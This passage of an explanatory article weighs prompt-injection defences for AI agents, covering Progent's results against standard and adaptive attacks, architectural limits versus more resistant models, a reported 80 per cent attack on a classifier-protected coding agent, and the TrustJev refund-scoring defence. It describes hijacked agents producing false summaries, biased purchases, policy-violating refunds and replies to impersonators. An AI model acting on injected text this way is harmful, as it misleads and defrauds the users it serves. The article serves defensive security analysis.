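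| Environment | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | User tasks solved under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack, but the comparison between the standard and adaptive attacks is much weaker evidence. The percentages correspond to 17 successes for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one, each out of 480 attempts. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack did better, with eight successes instead of four. The study puts that rise within one standard deviation, but the deviations it reports, 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points, are both smaller than the rise of 1.8.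 The three runs also repeated the same tasks at temperature zero, so their close agreement is little evidence of how other tasks would turn out.

The researchers suggest that their attack may have been weak. Wording that made the action look harmless to the policy model was also less insistent to the agent. The office results don't help settle this, because the small model didn't follow the injected instructions there even without a defence. With Progent, the agent also solved far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

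The study has not been peer reviewed, and it comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds its products on this kind of defence. But Progent also withstood the adaptive attack by Ma and colleagues, so two independent groups have now failed to break it. Neither result covers an attack that reaches its goal using only calls the policy permits. The LaunchSafe researchers plan to test this next.

### Architecture or a more resistant model

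Progent's drawbacks are relevant to a wider disagreement about where security should come from. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, and he puts most weight on safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a particular use, he thinks a language model may be a poor choice for it. Willison's reason for not relying on a partial fix is that 99 per cent is "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will find the other 1 per cent.

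Such safeguards are also easier to test, because a tester can be far more confident that a mail server rejects outside recipients than that a model will always refuse.

Li and colleagues write, however, that useful agents often need broad capabilities, such as access to files, databases and credentials. Some tasks also require the agent to act on text from strangers. If the user asks the mail assistant to add any meeting request to the calendar, a stranger's email has to be able to change the calendar. Narisetty calls such tasks the deepest open problem for out-of-band defences, since the usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action.

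Users also loosen rules that get in their way. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. A strict rule doesn't protect anyone in those sessions, but a model that is more resistant to hijacking still does.

The same article contains the best evidence that models can become very resistant. An outside firm tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with the classifier on. With no safeguards beyond the models themselves, the average success rate was 0.09 per cent, which left the classifier almost nothing to improve. The benefit of a reviewing layer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the rate fell from 19.03 per cent with full access to 5.83 per cent with automatic review.

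The attackers, however, had optimised their injections against an older Claude model, not the systems in the test. Later that month, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the classifier-protected agent that he says works 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic had already said in its own article that the classifier does not eliminate risk. The NCSC's position is therefore stronger for harms that a rule can describe, such as sending contracts to strangers, since it is better to block the action than to rely on a low attack success rate.

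### Harms that break no rule

A hijacked model can give the user a false summary without calling a tool. In an assumed-hijack test, the tester can leave a cancelled flight out of the prepared output, and the assistant will display the text as intended, with no missing permission and no data leak. CaMeL doesn't aim to prevent such harms, as Narisetty points out, and Meta lists misinformation in the reply among the things its rule doesn't prevent. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests, doesn't prevent it either. According to the help page that Willison quotes, an injection could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response".

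Permission checks can also miss biased recommendations. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less. A permission check will pass this purchase if the user has authorised it. Similarly, in the shopping experiment, the seller's text steered the assistant without making it do anything it wasn't allowed to do.

The hardest cases for the mail assistant are harmful actions that fall within its task. The user asked it to answer anyone waiting for a reply, which includes the attacker. Suppose the attacker poses as the hotel and asks the user to confirm new bank details. A confirmation would go to a permitted recipient, contain no confidential file and do what the user requested, but it could lead to a stolen payment.

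*TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in its simplest form. A model reads a customer's email and can choose only "approve" or "manual review". The company's policy allows automatic refunds of up to $5. A customer asks for $200 and adds an instruction to skip the checks. If the model approves the refund, it violates the policy even though "approve" is one of its permitted options.

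Their defence limits how far the email can shift the choice. The model first gives each option a policy score without access to the email, then adds a correction based on the email:

final score = policy score + correction, where the correction lies between −β and +β

The limit β also depends only on the policy and the options. The email can lower the leading option by at most β and raise a rival by at most β, so it cannot change the decision if the leading option is ahead by more than 2β.

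This guarantee applies only when the policy alone determines the decision. A refund depends on the amount in the email, so the policy scores have to let the email's contents affect the decision, and an attacker can try to exploit that. In such cases the protection comes from training. On a fixed pool of 32 attacks per case, the model got every answer right in 95.77 per cent of cases, compared with 80.98 per cent for the best alternative. At least one attack worked in about one case in 24, and attackers who adapt might find more attacks that work.

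The developer can solve part of the refund problem by making the payment software refuse any automatic refund above $5, whatever the model outputs. If this rule were missing, an assumed-hijack test would reveal that as soon as the prepared output approved $200. Other decisions can't be protected by a limit like this. For example, Xu and colleagues are exploring a system that rates the severity of technical alerts, where a department could insert text that plays down a serious incident. Every severity level is a permitted answer, so no limit on the output can identify the wrong one.

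The argument for more resistant models is right for these harms, because the attacker is targeting the model's judgement. The main protections left are lowering the attack's success rate and having people check the result. The mail assistant's owner can help those people by showing the original message beside the summary. The owner can also use the assumed-hijack test to decide where to focus adaptive attacks. Trying 3,000 wordings of a request for contracts is a waste if a rule already blocks every way of sending them, and those attempts would be more useful for testing whether the model can be made to produce false summaries and misleading replies. An office that pays invoices based on the assistant's summaries still needs someone to read the invoices, or it should not use the assistant for that job.
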